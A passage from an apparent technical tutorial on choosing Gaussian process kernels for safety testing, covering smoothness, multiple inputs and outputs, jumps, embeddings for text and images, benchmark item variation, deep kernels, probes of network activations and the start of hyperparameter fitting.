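At a distance of 2, the squared exponential and all three Matérn kernels have almost the same correlation. They differ in how the correlation leaves 1 as the distance grows from zero, and this determines how smooth the functions are. To see why, consider the average slope of the function over a small step h, which is [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h. If ρ(h) is the correlation at distance h, this slope has variance

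2(1 − ρ(h))/h².

If a random function has unit variance and correlation ρ(h) between points a distance h apart, its average slope over a step h has variance 2(1 − ρ(h))/h². For the squared exponential kernel, 1 − ρ(h) is close to h²/2ℓ² for small steps, so this variance approaches 1/ℓ² as the step shrinks, and the function has a well-defined slope. For Matérn 1/2, 1 − ρ(h) is close to h/ℓ, so the variance grows without limit. With a length scale of 1, the standard deviation of the Matérn 1/2 slope is 4.4 over a step of 0.1 and 14 over a step of 0.01, while for the squared exponential it is 1.0 over both. *The periodic zeta covariance function for Gaussian process regression* (2022) states the general rule that a random function with a stationary kernel (one that depends only on x − x′) has m derivatives in the mean-square sense if and only if the kernel has 2m derivatives at zero distance.

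The squared exponential gives a narrow band because it assumes functions so smooth that, in principle, knowing one exactly on any short interval determines it everywhere. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers this unrealistic for many physical processes and prefers the Matérn family. They consider the Matérn functions with smoothness parameter ν = 3/2 and ν = 5/2 perhaps the most interesting for machine learning, since ν = 1/2 is very rough and values of 7/2 or above are hard to distinguish from the squared exponential using noisy data.

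For safety testing, Matérn 5/2 or 3/2 seems the better starting point unless there is a physical reason to expect more smoothness. These kernels require more tests than a smoother kernel to reach the same stated confidence. In practice the difference is smaller than in the table, because the fitted length scale tends to be longer for a rougher kernel, which narrows its uncertainty band.

### Several inputs

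Inputs have different units and effects, so each usually gets its own length scale. The distance in the formulas then becomes

r² = (x₁ − x₁′)²/ℓ₁² + … + (x_D − x_D′)²/ℓ_D²

with the single ℓ set to 1. For the runway detector, one length scale would be in degrees of glide slope and the other in nautical miles. As the lecture slides Introduction to Machine Learning note, a very long length scale effectively removes its input from the model. This is helpful for an input that really has no effect. But if testers barely varied an input, the data may fit a very long length scale as well as a short one, and the long one gives narrow bands in conditions that nobody tried.

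A squared exponential kernel with several inputs is a product of one kernel per input, so the result of one test affects the prediction for another only if the two tests are close in every input. Adding the kernels instead gives functions of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), where each input has a separate, additive effect. Duvenaud compares multiplying kernels to a logical AND and adding them to an OR, since a sum is high if the tests are close in either input.

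Suppose testers have noiseless scores for a detector on a clear day, a clear night and a foggy day, and want to predict its score on a foggy night. With a sum of kernels, the prediction must equal the clear-night score plus the foggy-day score minus the clear-day score, so the posterior standard deviation is zero. With a product of kernels, and a correlation of 0.607 between day and night and between clear and foggy, the posterior standard deviation is still 63% of its prior value. If the detector works in darkness and in fog but not in both together, the additive model would be badly wrong while reporting no uncertainty.

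Additive kernels are still useful when there are many inputs, because testers can learn each effect separately. The posterior also splits into one curve per input, each with its own uncertainty band, so an engineer can see which inputs seem to matter. Rasmussen and Williams describe a compromise that adds a product kernel for each pair of inputs to the single-input kernels. This lets the model represent an interaction between fog and darkness, for example, but 20 inputs give 190 pairs.

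The kernel can also encode symmetries. Duvenaud shows that k(x, x′) + k(−x, x′) gives only functions with f(x) = f(−x), so a test at x also provides information about −x. This could halve the testing for an aircraft that drifts left or right of a centreline. Assuming this symmetry would be a mistake for the taxiing aircraft, because its camera is on one wing.

### Several outputs

Testers often measure several quantities at once, such as a vehicle's position error and its heading error, or the same quantity in a simulator and on the road. They can fit an independent Gaussian process to each. Alternatively, coregionalization treats the output's label as a further input:

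k((x, i), (x′, j)) = B_ij k(x, x′)

Here i and j label the outputs, and B is a positive semi-definite matrix. Its diagonal entries scale the outputs' variances, and its off-diagonal entries set how strongly the outputs vary together. Geostatisticians have long used models of this kind, under the name cokriging, to predict one mineral's concentration from measurements of another.

Let output 1 be a vehicle's stopping distance in simulation and output 2 its stopping distance on the road, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, and let B₁₂ be 0.9. A noiseless simulation at some speed then reduces the standard deviation of the road result at that speed to 0.44, whereas with independent models it would stay at 1. This reduction depends entirely on the value of B₁₂, so if the simulator is less faithful than 0.9 implies, the joint model understates the uncertainty about the road result.

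Modelling the outputs jointly helps most when they are tested at different inputs or measured with noise. If every test measures every output without noise, the joint model makes the same predictions for each output as an independent model with the same k.

The correlation can also affect risk even where it doesn't change the individual predictions. Suppose that two detectors back each other up and each has a 5% chance of exceeding its error limit. If their errors are independent, both exceed the limit together 0.25% of the time. If the errors are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, both do so about 3% of the time. Independent models can therefore understate the chance that a backup fails along with the primary system by a factor of more than ten. They also overstate the chance that at least one detector exceeds its limit, giving 9.8% instead of about 7%.

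A joint model requires more computation and has more parameters. With n tests and D outputs, its covariance matrix has nD rows instead of n, and B has D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 55 for ten outputs. Using a single k also gives every output the same length scales. Summing several terms, each with its own B and k, lets the length scales differ but adds even more parameters to estimate.

### Abrupt switches

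All the kernels in the table except the linear one are stationary, which means the prior has the same roughness and variance everywhere. *A Unifying Perspective on Non-Stationary Kernels for Deeper Gaussian Processes* (Noack, Luo and Risser, 2023) says that the vast majority of applied studies use stationary kernels because they are convenient and have few hyperparameters, even though real data are almost never exactly stationary.

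Stationary kernels are badly suited to functions with jumps. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (Flowers, Franck and colleagues, 2025) fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to 100 points from a sine wave shifted up by 10 units between x = 50 and x = 70. The fit smoothed over both jumps, treated the sine wave as noise, and gave an uncertainty band of the same excessive width everywhere. For a prediction at x = 45, the kernel gives the points at x = 35 and x = 55 equal covariance because they are equally far away, even though only x = 35 is on the same side of the jump.

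Fitting the length scale can make predictions worse. Duvenaud explains that a jump or a kink can drive the fitted length scale so low that the posterior mean returns to zero almost everywhere between tests. Otherwise, the mean may oscillate around the jump. A fitted length scale that keeps shrinking as more data come in is a warning sign.

Robots run into this problem whenever they touch something. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, note that common methods for learning robot dynamics assume continuous motion, and so make unrealistic predictions about impacts and about objects that stick through friction. They instead learn quantities that vary smoothly, such as the distance between two bodies, and derive the jump from the physics of contact. Their method produced realistic impacts after training on 60 seconds of real data. It suits problems where the physics is known, and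 a Gaussian process could also model such a distance.

When engineers know where the switch is, they can build it into the kernel. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) does this for the friction in a robot's joints, which changes abruptly when a joint starts to move. The model is

f(x) = a(x) f_static(x) + f_moving(x)

where a(x) is 1 when the joint's speed is below a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its kernel is a(x)a(x′)k_static(x, x′) + k_moving(x, x′), which the rules for combining kernels make valid. The additional term lets the function jump at the threshold without making it rough anywhere else. Of course, a threshold in the wrong place puts the jump in the wrong place.

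When the jump's location is unknown but the outputs fall into two distinct levels, Flowers and colleagues estimate the location from the data. They group the outputs into high and low, train a classifier to predict the group from the inputs, and add the predicted probability of the high group as an input to the Gaussian process. Points on opposite sides of the jump are then far apart in the new input. They also fit a separate local model around each prediction, using only nearby data. Together, the two changes gave a nearly perfect fit to the sine wave. Local models alone work poorly near a jump. In one illustration, the 50 points nearest the prediction included many from the wrong side of the jump, and only the nearest 13 were all from the right side. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) adds that such mixing is hard to avoid near boundaries and with more inputs.

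The grouping step needs two well-separated levels and an accurate classifier. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) used the same idea with a neural network instead of a Gaussian process. On one data set, replacing a classifier that was 99.98% accurate with one that was 82% accurate raised the predictions' error score from 0.009 to 0.024.

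The paper also measured how well a stationary model predicts a function with a jump. The test functions had two smooth regimes with average levels 13 units apart, noise with a standard deviation of 2, and 1,600 training points. A Matérn 5/2 model had a root-mean-square error of 2.51 with two inputs and 3.12 with four. The network's errors were 2.17 and 2.25, close to the 2 that noise alone would produce. But with four inputs, its nominal 90% intervals were overconfident and contained only 85% of the results. Results on smooth problems were mixed. The network outperformed a Matérn 5/2 model on a smooth function of ten inputs, but its error after 500 simulations of satellite drag was 1.19%, compared with 0.97% for a deep Gaussian process.

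A system with several distinct modes can be modelled with one Gaussian process per mode. *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks* (2025) takes this approach, which requires training data labelled with the mode and a separate predictor of which mode is active. *Data-efficient Model Learning and Prediction for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks* (2019) instead finds the modes from the data. In a simulation, a block slid freely, stuck at a point of high friction, and sometimes broke loose, its speed jumping to 5 metres per second. With 40 training trials, the predictions followed both discontinuities well, but the method also found an unnecessary mode in the middle of the free motion.

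Near a boundary, it may be impossible to tell which mode is right. *Support-Safe Variational Hybrid Filtering for Contact-Mode and Sparse-Law Recovery* (2026) points out that one observation can fit several contact modes, and that a tracking method which gives zero probability to a possible change of mode can permanently lose the mode the robot actually follows. Averaging the modes into one normal distribution is also risky. If a gripper's force will be 0 newtons without contact and 10 newtons with it, and the two are equally likely, the mean and standard deviation are both 5 newtons. A normal distribution with these values gives a 27% chance of exceeding 8 newtons, but the true chance is 50%.

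### Regions of differing roughness

A function can also vary slowly in one region and rapidly in another without any jump. Noack and colleagues show a stationary model fitted to 40 evenly spaced points from a function that oscillates rapidly at both ends and is nearly straight in the middle. The model's uncertainty in the middle was needlessly large.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a squared exponential model uses a length scale of 1, which is right for most of the input space, but the true length scale in one region is 0.5. Halfway between two noiseless tests 1 unit apart in that region, the model gives a standard deviation of 0.17, but the typical prediction error is 0.59, more than three times as large. If the region is small, the average coverage over the whole space could still look acceptable.

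The easiest remedy is to choose better coordinates. Doubling the distance to a runway makes it look about half as large, whether the change is from 0.1 to 0.2 nautical miles or from 2 to 4. These two changes are equally large in the logarithm of distance, so if the detector's performance depends mainly on apparent size, one length scale may suit the whole approach.

One might also try to make the length scale a function of position, ℓ(x). Simply inserting it into the squared exponential formula does not generally give a valid kernel. Rasmussen and Williams give a valid version that Mark Gibbs derived in 1997. For one input it is

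k(x, x′) = √(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x′) / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²)) · exp(−(x − x′)² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x′)²)).

The square root limits the correlation between inputs with different length scales. Two inputs with length scales of 0.5 and 2 can have a correlation of at most 0.69, however close together they are. A sudden change in the length scale therefore also weakens the correlation between the regions on either side, which the user may not have intended.

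More flexible methods learn the non-stationarity from data. A kernel of the form a(x)a(x′)k(x, x′) can have a different signal variance in each region. A deep kernel first passes the inputs through a neural network, which learns the coordinates the kernel uses. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another, which generally makes exact inference impossible. Noack and colleagues think the benefits of non-stationary kernels far outweigh the risks, but the drawbacks they list include overfitting, difficult optimisation and loss of interpretability. If there are only a few hundred safety tests, a neural network inside the kernel can easily have more weights than there are data points.

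Before using a nonstationary kernel, a tester can check whether it is needed. Noack and colleagues repeatedly pick a small region at random, fit a stationary model to points in it, and record the length scale and signal variance. Widely scattered values suggest that a single stationary kernel is inadequate, although small samples will produce some scatter even when it is adequate.

### Many inputs

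With many inputs, almost every new condition is far from all the tests. If each of D inputs ranges from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random points is D/6. With a length scale of 0.5, the squared exponential correlation at that distance is 0.51 for two inputs, 0.04 for ten and 0.001 for twenty. A grid with five values per input has 25 points for two inputs and almost ten million for ten. So with twenty relevant inputs and a few hundred tests, the posterior is practically the same as the prior nearly everywhere. The wide band is correct but not very useful. Narrow bands would require long length scales or some other strong assumption about the function.

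The problem is easier when only a few inputs or combinations of inputs matter. Duvenaud suggests the kernel k(Ax, Ax′), where the matrix A reduces the inputs to a few weighted sums, plus a small ordinary kernel in case the reduction misses something. *Generative Bayesian Computation* includes a smooth ten-input example in which five inputs have no effect. The function ranges over roughly 30 units, and in single runs the error of a Matérn 5/2 model fell from 1.26 with 500 points to 0.64 with 2,000. For images and text, people usually apply kernels to learned summaries, as the taxiing study did with its camera images.

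### From engineering knowledge to a kernel

An engineer can make most of these choices before looking at any results:

1. Choose coordinates in which equal steps have roughly equal effects. Use the sine and cosine for angles, and consider logarithms for distances and other quantities that vary by large factors.
2. List the places where behaviour might switch, such as contact, saturation or a change of operating mode. Put known switches into the kernel, and plan extra tests around suspected ones.
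3. Decide how smooth the function is. Matérn 5/2 is a reasonable default. Choose 3/2 if the slope can change erratically and 1/2 if the quantity has no meaningful slope.
4. Multiply kernels across inputs unless there is a good reason to believe that the effects simply add.
5. Add a trend, a cycle, a symmetry or a link between outputs only if the engineer could defend it outside the tested range.
6. Set rough values for the signal variance and length scales, which the data can refine later.

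For the last step, Rasmussen and Williams give a formula for how often a random curve crosses a given level. A squared exponential curve rises through its mean about once every 6.3 length scales, compared with 4.9 for Matérn 5/2 and 3.6 for Matérn 3/2. If an engineer expects an error to swing up and down about once every 50 metres, a Matérn 5/2 length scale of about 10 metres is therefore a sensible first guess.

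The next step is to draw functions from the prior and plot them. If a grid of input points has prior mean vector m and covariance matrix K, each draw is m + Lz, where L is the Cholesky factor of K (so LLᵀ = K) and z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. About thirty plots are usually enough to reveal a bad choice of covariance function. When the function has several inputs, one can plot slices that vary only one or two of them.

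Suppose a Gaussian process prior models an aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline as a function of how far it has taxied, with a zero mean, a Matérn 5/2 kernel and a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the length scale is 2 metres, the path's slope has a standard deviation of 0.65, so paths drawn from the prior often run at 30 degrees or more to the runway, which is unrealistic for a taxiing aircraft. A length scale of 50 metres reduces the typical angle to about 1.5 degrees.

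The draws would still go beyond 2 metres too often for someone who thinks the aircraft rarely does. By the crossing formula, this prior implies about 1.1 excursions past the limit per kilometre. Reducing the prior standard deviation to 0.58 metres lowers this to about one every 50 kilometres. A tester should be wary of reducing it further just because the system is supposed to be safe, since a prior that nearly rules out failures will also give narrow uncertainty bands where there are no tests.

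For pass/fail models, it is better to plot the pass probability Φ(f(x)) than f, because a prior that looks cautious for f can imply extreme pass rates. For example, a prior standard deviation of 10 for f puts 82% of the prior probability on pass rates below 1% or above 99%. A single pass then raises the probability of a pass rate above 99% at that input from 41% to about 82%, which is far too much to conclude from one test.

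The draws also show behaviour that the prior leaves out. If an engineer knows that the aircraft lurches when one brake engages, and none of the thirty plots contains anything like a lurch, the kernel needs a term that switches the function's behaviour when the brake engages, because changing the length scale won't fix the omission.

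## Covariance functions for text, images and network activations

The Matérn and squared exponential kernels depend on the distance between two inputs. Inputs measured in angles or nautical miles have a natural distance, but written questions and photographs have no natural coordinates. The usual solution is to pass each input x through a trained neural network, take the list of numbers φ(x) that one of its layers produces, and apply an ordinary kernel to these lists. People call such a list an embedding, or a vector of activations when it comes from inside the network they are studying.

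The linear kernel, s²φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), makes the function a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. As with the straight-line prior, a limited number of noiseless tests can remove all uncertainty about the function (768 tests for an embedding with 768 entries). A Matérn kernel on the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) avoids this. Many people first scale embeddings to length 1. If θ is the angle between two scaled embeddings, their squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so both kernels depend only on θ.

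A Gaussian process whose covariance function compares embeddings assumes that the system under test behaves similarly on inputs with similar embeddings. This can easily be false, because most text embeddings come from networks trained to place texts with related meanings close together. "Which suppliers have open orders?" and "Which suppliers have never had an open order?" are about the same subject, but a language model might answer only the first correctly.

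### How far similarity reaches

Pourhabib (2026), in *Robust Active Learning for Few-Shot Example Selection in Text-to-SQL*, put a Gaussian process prior on how accurately a language model turns questions into database queries. The method embedded each question in 2,048 dimensions, compressed the embedding to 30, and used a Matérn 1/2 kernel. The aim was to choose which questions experts should answer to provide examples for the model's prompt.

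The study also tested how close two questions' embeddings must be for the experts' reference queries to be similar, by comparing those queries for every pair of questions. In a company's supply-chain data, the average match score was 0.445 for the tenth of pairs with the closest embeddings and between 0.30 and 0.33 for each of the other tenths. On a public benchmark, it was 0.430 for the closest tenth and about 0.41 elsewhere. So embedding distance was informative only at short range, and it was barely informative on the public benchmark. This is indirect evidence, since two questions with similar reference queries can still differ in how often a model gets them right.

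Pourhabib found that picking one question at random from each subject area scored as well against the reference queries as the Gaussian process's choices. The gain over unrestricted random selection came from the subject labels. A tester with such labels could therefore add a kernel term that gives questions in the same area a shared covariance.

The choice of embedding also matters. In *No Free Lunch in Active Learning*, Rauch, Wirth and colleagues (2025) compared seven embedding models on ten text classification tasks and found that the best rule for choosing which examples to label varied with both the embedding and the task. They used a linear classifier, but a Gaussian process on the same embeddings would use the same distances between examples.

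### Near-identical questions with different results

Results can differ even between inputs that are very close together. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested language models on 544 easy questions, many of them about images. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, wording or layout but require the same skill. At least three of four people solved each original. The team ran 18 models six times on every question and estimated the chance that a model would answer every question in a family correctly four times.

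The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average for all 16 attempts was 86%. Comparing this with what different patterns of failure would produce helps to show which results are correlated:

| Pattern of failures in the five best models | Chance that all 16 attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| Every attempt fails independently at the same rate | 60% |
| Repeats agree as much as observed, but variants fail independently | 83% |
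| Observed | 86% |
| Each family always succeeds or always fails | 97% |

Repeated attempts at the same question clearly tend to agree, but variants of a question agree only slightly more than unrelated questions would. For the top 12 models, Kelly and colleagues estimated the correlation within families of four related questions at 0.09 to 0.20. In 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, only one of the four questions had failures.

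These correlations are between results, and the correlation between values of the hidden function f in a pass/fail model is higher. With a failure rate of 5%, correlations of 0.1 and 0.2 between pass/fail results correspond to about 0.3 and 0.5 between the normal variables behind them. But an ordinary kernel on embeddings gives near-identical questions a correlation close to 1. The remedy is to add a term for variation that belongs to one item alone:

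k(x, x′) = s² k₀(φ(x), φ(x′)) + t² [x = x′]

Here k₀ is a kernel with unit variance, and the bracket is 1 if x and x′ are the same question and 0 otherwise. Suppose s² is 0.4, t² is 0.6 and k₀ is nearly 1 within a family. Learning f exactly for one variant lowers the standard deviation for another from 1 to 0.92. Learning it for three variants lowers it to 0.86, and no number of variants can lower it below 0.77. Without the item term, one variant would lower it almost to zero.

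The item term differs from observation noise because it stays the same when the tester repeats a question. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall in the 16-attempt score to questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and half to questions it got wrong only sometimes. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) provides separate evidence that questions differ persistently. It splits 50 answers per question from Qwen3-8B into two halves, and the questions' success rates in the two halves had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 on each of six benchmarks. A statistical model that treated this variation as noise would attribute a question's repeated failures to chance.

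Item terms largely cancel in an average over many questions, so they matter less for a benchmark score than for a claim about every question. They may also be smaller for everyday questions than for these. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the benchmark contains more isolated failures than ordinary use would, and it makes sense to estimate the item term from one's own tests. Half the average squared difference between results for near-identical items estimates t² + σ², and the same calculation for repeats of one item estimates σ². Geostatisticians call this short-range variation the nugget effect, after the gold nuggets that make neighbouring ore samples differ.

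The isolated failures are partly predictable, because different models often fail on the same variant. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. That variant had 78 failed runs out of 108, while the other three had 11 in total. Earlier models' scores can therefore supply covariances that embeddings miss.

### Training the network and the kernel together

A general-purpose embedding may emphasise the wrong features for a given task. Deep kernel learning instead trains the network for that task. As *Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026) explains, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights and the kernel's hyperparameters together to maximise the marginal likelihood (the probability density of the observed results, with the unknown function averaged out). For a runway detector, such a network might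 learn to represent contrast and ignore the colour of the grass.

However, the marginal likelihood averages over functions but not over the network's weights, of which there may be millions. Suppose ten tests all give a safety margin of 1, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. The marginal likelihood is about 900,000 times higher if the ten function values are perfectly correlated than if they are independent. The network can make them perfectly correlated by mapping all ten inputs to the same point.

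That would be reasonable if the ten inputs were alike. But a network that has learned to ignore most differences between images may also map an image from untested conditions, such as fog, to the same point. The posterior standard deviation there would still be 0.10. Researchers call this feature collapse. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) attributes it to the way deep learning interacts with the marginal likelihood, and notes that it makes deep kernels overconfident.

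One response is to change how the model is fitted. *DTI-GP* (2025), which predicts whether drugs interact with particular proteins, uses an approximate classification method that trains on small batches of data. The paper cites earlier work in which this method gave well-calibrated results with deep kernels. However, good calibration on data similar to the training set doesn't rule out collapse on unfamiliar inputs.

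### Keeping unlike inputs apart

Another response is to restrict the network. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) limits how much the network can stretch distances, following a 2021 proposal by van Amersfoort and colleagues. Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), in 2020. It restricts the network's hidden layers and replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

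Limiting how much the layers can stretch distances prevents collapse because the layers are residual, meaning that each one adds a correction h(x) to its input x. If the corrections for two inputs differ by at most c times the distance between the inputs, with c below 1, the distance after the layer is between 1 − c and 1 + c times the distance before it. For ten layers with c = 0.1, the final distance is between 0.35 and 2.6 times the original. Without the residual connections, a network could map every input to zero and still satisfy the limit. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by scaling down any weight matrix that could stretch a vector too much.

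With c = 0.9, the lower limit after ten layers is one ten-billionth of the original distance, so the guarantee is almost worthless. A small c gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the network less freedom to learn useful features. A small c also preserves distances that don't matter, such as those between bright and dark images of the same runway. Distance preservation reduces the risk of false confidence but doesn't produce a good distance measure.

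Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, compared SNGP with other methods on networks that classify photographs of ten kinds of object. They tested whether each method gave higher uncertainty to photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not been trained on. AUROC, the usual score, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

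| Method | AUROC, 44-layer network | AUROC, 56-layer network | Test time, 56-layer network (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.885 | 0.924 | 0.9 |
| SNGP | 0.901 | 0.940 | 3.0 |
| Gaussian process on a subset of the data | 0.897 | 0.936 | 382 |
| VaLLA, approximate inference over the weights | 0.928 | 0.960 | 364 |
| GAPA, the paper's own method | 0.931 | 0.953 | 3.3 |

SNGP improved on the ordinary network by only 0.016 in each case. GAPA did better in about the same time, and it works on a network that is already trained. It places a Gaussian process on each neuron's activation function, the curve that turns the neuron's input into its output. The prior mean is the original curve, and the observations are points on that curve recorded from training data. Every observation equals its prior mean, so the network's predictions stay the same, but the posterior variance grows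 as activations move away from the recorded ones. GAPA passes these variances through the remaining layers to the output.

Anyone can calculate the curve at any point, so its value is not really in doubt, and GAPA's variance is best understood as a measure of distance from the training data. Like the alarm proposed in the taxiing study, it detects unfamiliar images rather than errors.

### Why very wide random networks are Gaussian processes

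Neural networks and Gaussian processes also have a mathematical connection, which people sometimes take to say more about trained networks than it does. Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = (1/√H) Σⱼ vⱼ h(wⱼᵀx).

Here h is the activation function, and we draw all the weights vⱼ and wⱼ independently at random, with mean zero. The argument has four steps:

1. For a fixed input x, each hidden unit contributes an independent random number from the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their scaled sum approaches a normal distribution as H grows.
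2. For two inputs, each unit contributes a pair of numbers. The same theorem for pairs makes f(x) and f(x′) jointly normal in the limit. This works for any finite list of inputs, so the limit is a Gaussian process.
3. Its kernel is the variance of vⱼ times the average of h(wᵀx)h(wᵀx′) over random w.
4. For deeper networks, Lee and colleagues applied the argument one layer at a time in 2017.

If h is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights in w are standard normal, the correlation between f(x) and f(x′) depends only on the angle between the inputs. The correlation is 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. For finite H, the distribution has somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. With normally distributed weights, the excess kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a normal distribution) is 15/H, or 0.15 for 100 units.

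The result describes networks with random weights. A deployed network is a single trained function, and the spread between random networks doesn't measure how wrong that function is on an untested input. Conditioning the limiting Gaussian process on data corresponds to Bayesian inference over all the weights, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Jacot and colleagues' 2018 theory of the neural tangent kernel covers gradient descent in very wide networks, but there too the kernel stays fixed during training. In real networks, the hidden units change to suit the task, which is largely why their embeddings are useful. So knowing that a very wide random version of a language model would be a Gaussian process isn't enough to derive error bars for the trained model.

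### Gaussian process probes

A kernel on activations can also help show what a trained network represents. A probe is a small classifier used to detect a concept, such as "dog", from a network's activations. When an ordinary probe gives a probability of 50%, the user can't tell whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, designed a probe that separates the two. In their example of aleatoric uncertainty, only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, because the category is fuzzy. Someone who has just seen an olive in a martini glass and heard it called a "blicket" may be equally unsure whether an olive on a tree is a blicket, but that uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of examples.

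The probe is a probability distribution over classifiers. For an activation vector a, the probability that the concept applies is g(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−f(a))), where f is the difference between two Gaussian processes, one for positive labels and one for negative. The fitting method is a two-class version of the Dirichlet transformation by Milios and colleagues, so the posterior of f has an exact formula. Each of the two processes has the kernel

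k(a, a′) = v (aᵀa′ + 1) / √((‖a‖² + 1)(‖a′‖² + 1)).

This covariance is v times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, after appending a 1 to each. The constant v is log(1 + 1/ε), where the prior for g(a) is a Beta(ε, ε) distribution. Wang and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.1, which puts most of the probability near 0 and 1 and amounts to assuming that concepts are usually clear-cut. They also gave each label the weight of five observations. Under exact Beta distributions, a single positive label would then raise the expected probability at that input from 0.5 to 0.98.

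The probe reports three numbers:

- The judged probability is the average of g(a).
- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a), and is higher when the probe has more information about that probability.
- Alea is the average entropy of the label given g(a), and measures fuzziness. It ranges from 0 for a certain label to 0.69 for a coin flip.

For "fruit", the probe gave an olive a judged probability of 57%, with an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For "blicket", it gave 91%, 0.49 and 0.22. The low episteme correctly indicates a lack of examples, but 91% is a high probability for a guess. Alea can also be misleading when episteme is low. With no labels, a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior has an average alea of only 0.13. This reflects the prior's assumption that concepts are clear-cut, rather than evidence about the concept in question.

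Wang and colleagues tested the probe on computer-generated images of a single object in a room, with known colours, shapes and sizes. They trained three image classifiers: one on all these features, one on shape and size, and one on colour. The probes performed about as well as ordinary linear probes, and needed as few as 10 labelled examples for colours. The classifier trained on shape and size still represented colour well, presumably because it needed colour to separate the object from the background.

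To create fuzzy concepts, the team randomly changed positive labels to negative, keeping each positive label with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The Gaussian process probe's estimates followed the true probabilities more closely than those of an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the labels. With a true probability of 0.5 and eight or more examples, the ensemble gave many predictions near 0 or 1, while the Gaussian process probe's confident estimates clustered around 0.5. With a true probability of 0.25, the Gaussian process probe ranked positive images above negative ones almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only about 50% because it correctly gave most positive images a probability below 0.5.

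The probe also did about as well as the best alternatives at detecting unfamiliar images, on the generated images and in ten tasks with real photographs, such as telling dogs from snakes. The team measured unfamiliarity by the variance of f, which depends less on the choice of ε than episteme does. But the unfamiliar images were random coloured pixels, which are much easier to recognise as strange than a runway in fog. The kernel's linear form is another weakness, because with enough labels, any activation vector that is a weighted sum of familiar ones will get a low variance, even if the combination is new.

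### Activations of language models

Two later methods apply related models to language model activations. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, used Bayesian linear regression, which is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's. They fitted one set of regressions to questions the model had answered correctly and another to questions it had answered incorrectly. For a new question, they compared how well each set explained the activations, and a final regression turned these comparisons into a confidence score. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

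| Language model | Model's own probability for its answer | Probe on raw activations | Probe on Bayesian comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

The activations of Qwen3-8B contain information about its errors that its stated probabilities lack. But the Bayesian regressions improved on a simple probe of the raw activations by less than 0.001.

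Bergna and colleagues applied GAPA to Llama-3.2-3B, using about 12 million recorded activations from Wikipedia text. They then used the uncertainty of the model's predictions to try to distinguish other Wikipedia passages from general web text. With about 1,000 or more representative activations, GAPA did better than any uniform rescaling of the model's confidence, even one tuned on the test data. However, the team notes that the web text was probably familiar to Llama itself. GAPA detected only that the text differed from its own recorded sample.

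It also matters which token (a word or part of a word) the activations are read from. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a typo sharply rotates the activations at the affected token, and that the effect fades within a few tokens. A kernel based on angles would therefore treat a familiar request with a typo as unfamiliar if the probe used the activations at that token. Reading the activations a few tokens later largely avoids the problem.

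## Fitting the hyperparameters and computing with large data sets

Whether a kernel compares activations or physical inputs, someone has to set its length scales, its signal variance and usually a noise variance. The uncertainty band can depend more on these numbers than on the test results. For example, with a squared exponential kernel of signal variance 1 and one noiseless observation, the posterior standard deviation at distance 1 from the observation is 0.99 if the length scale is 0.5, 0.80 if it is 1, and 0.47 if it is 2. We can't use the observation to choose between these length scales, because a single result has the same normal distribution under all of them. Two results contain some information, since the length scale determines how similar they should be.

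### The marginal likelihood

By far the most common method, according to Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, is to choose the hyperparameters with the highest marginal likelihood. In the notation of the posterior formulas, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

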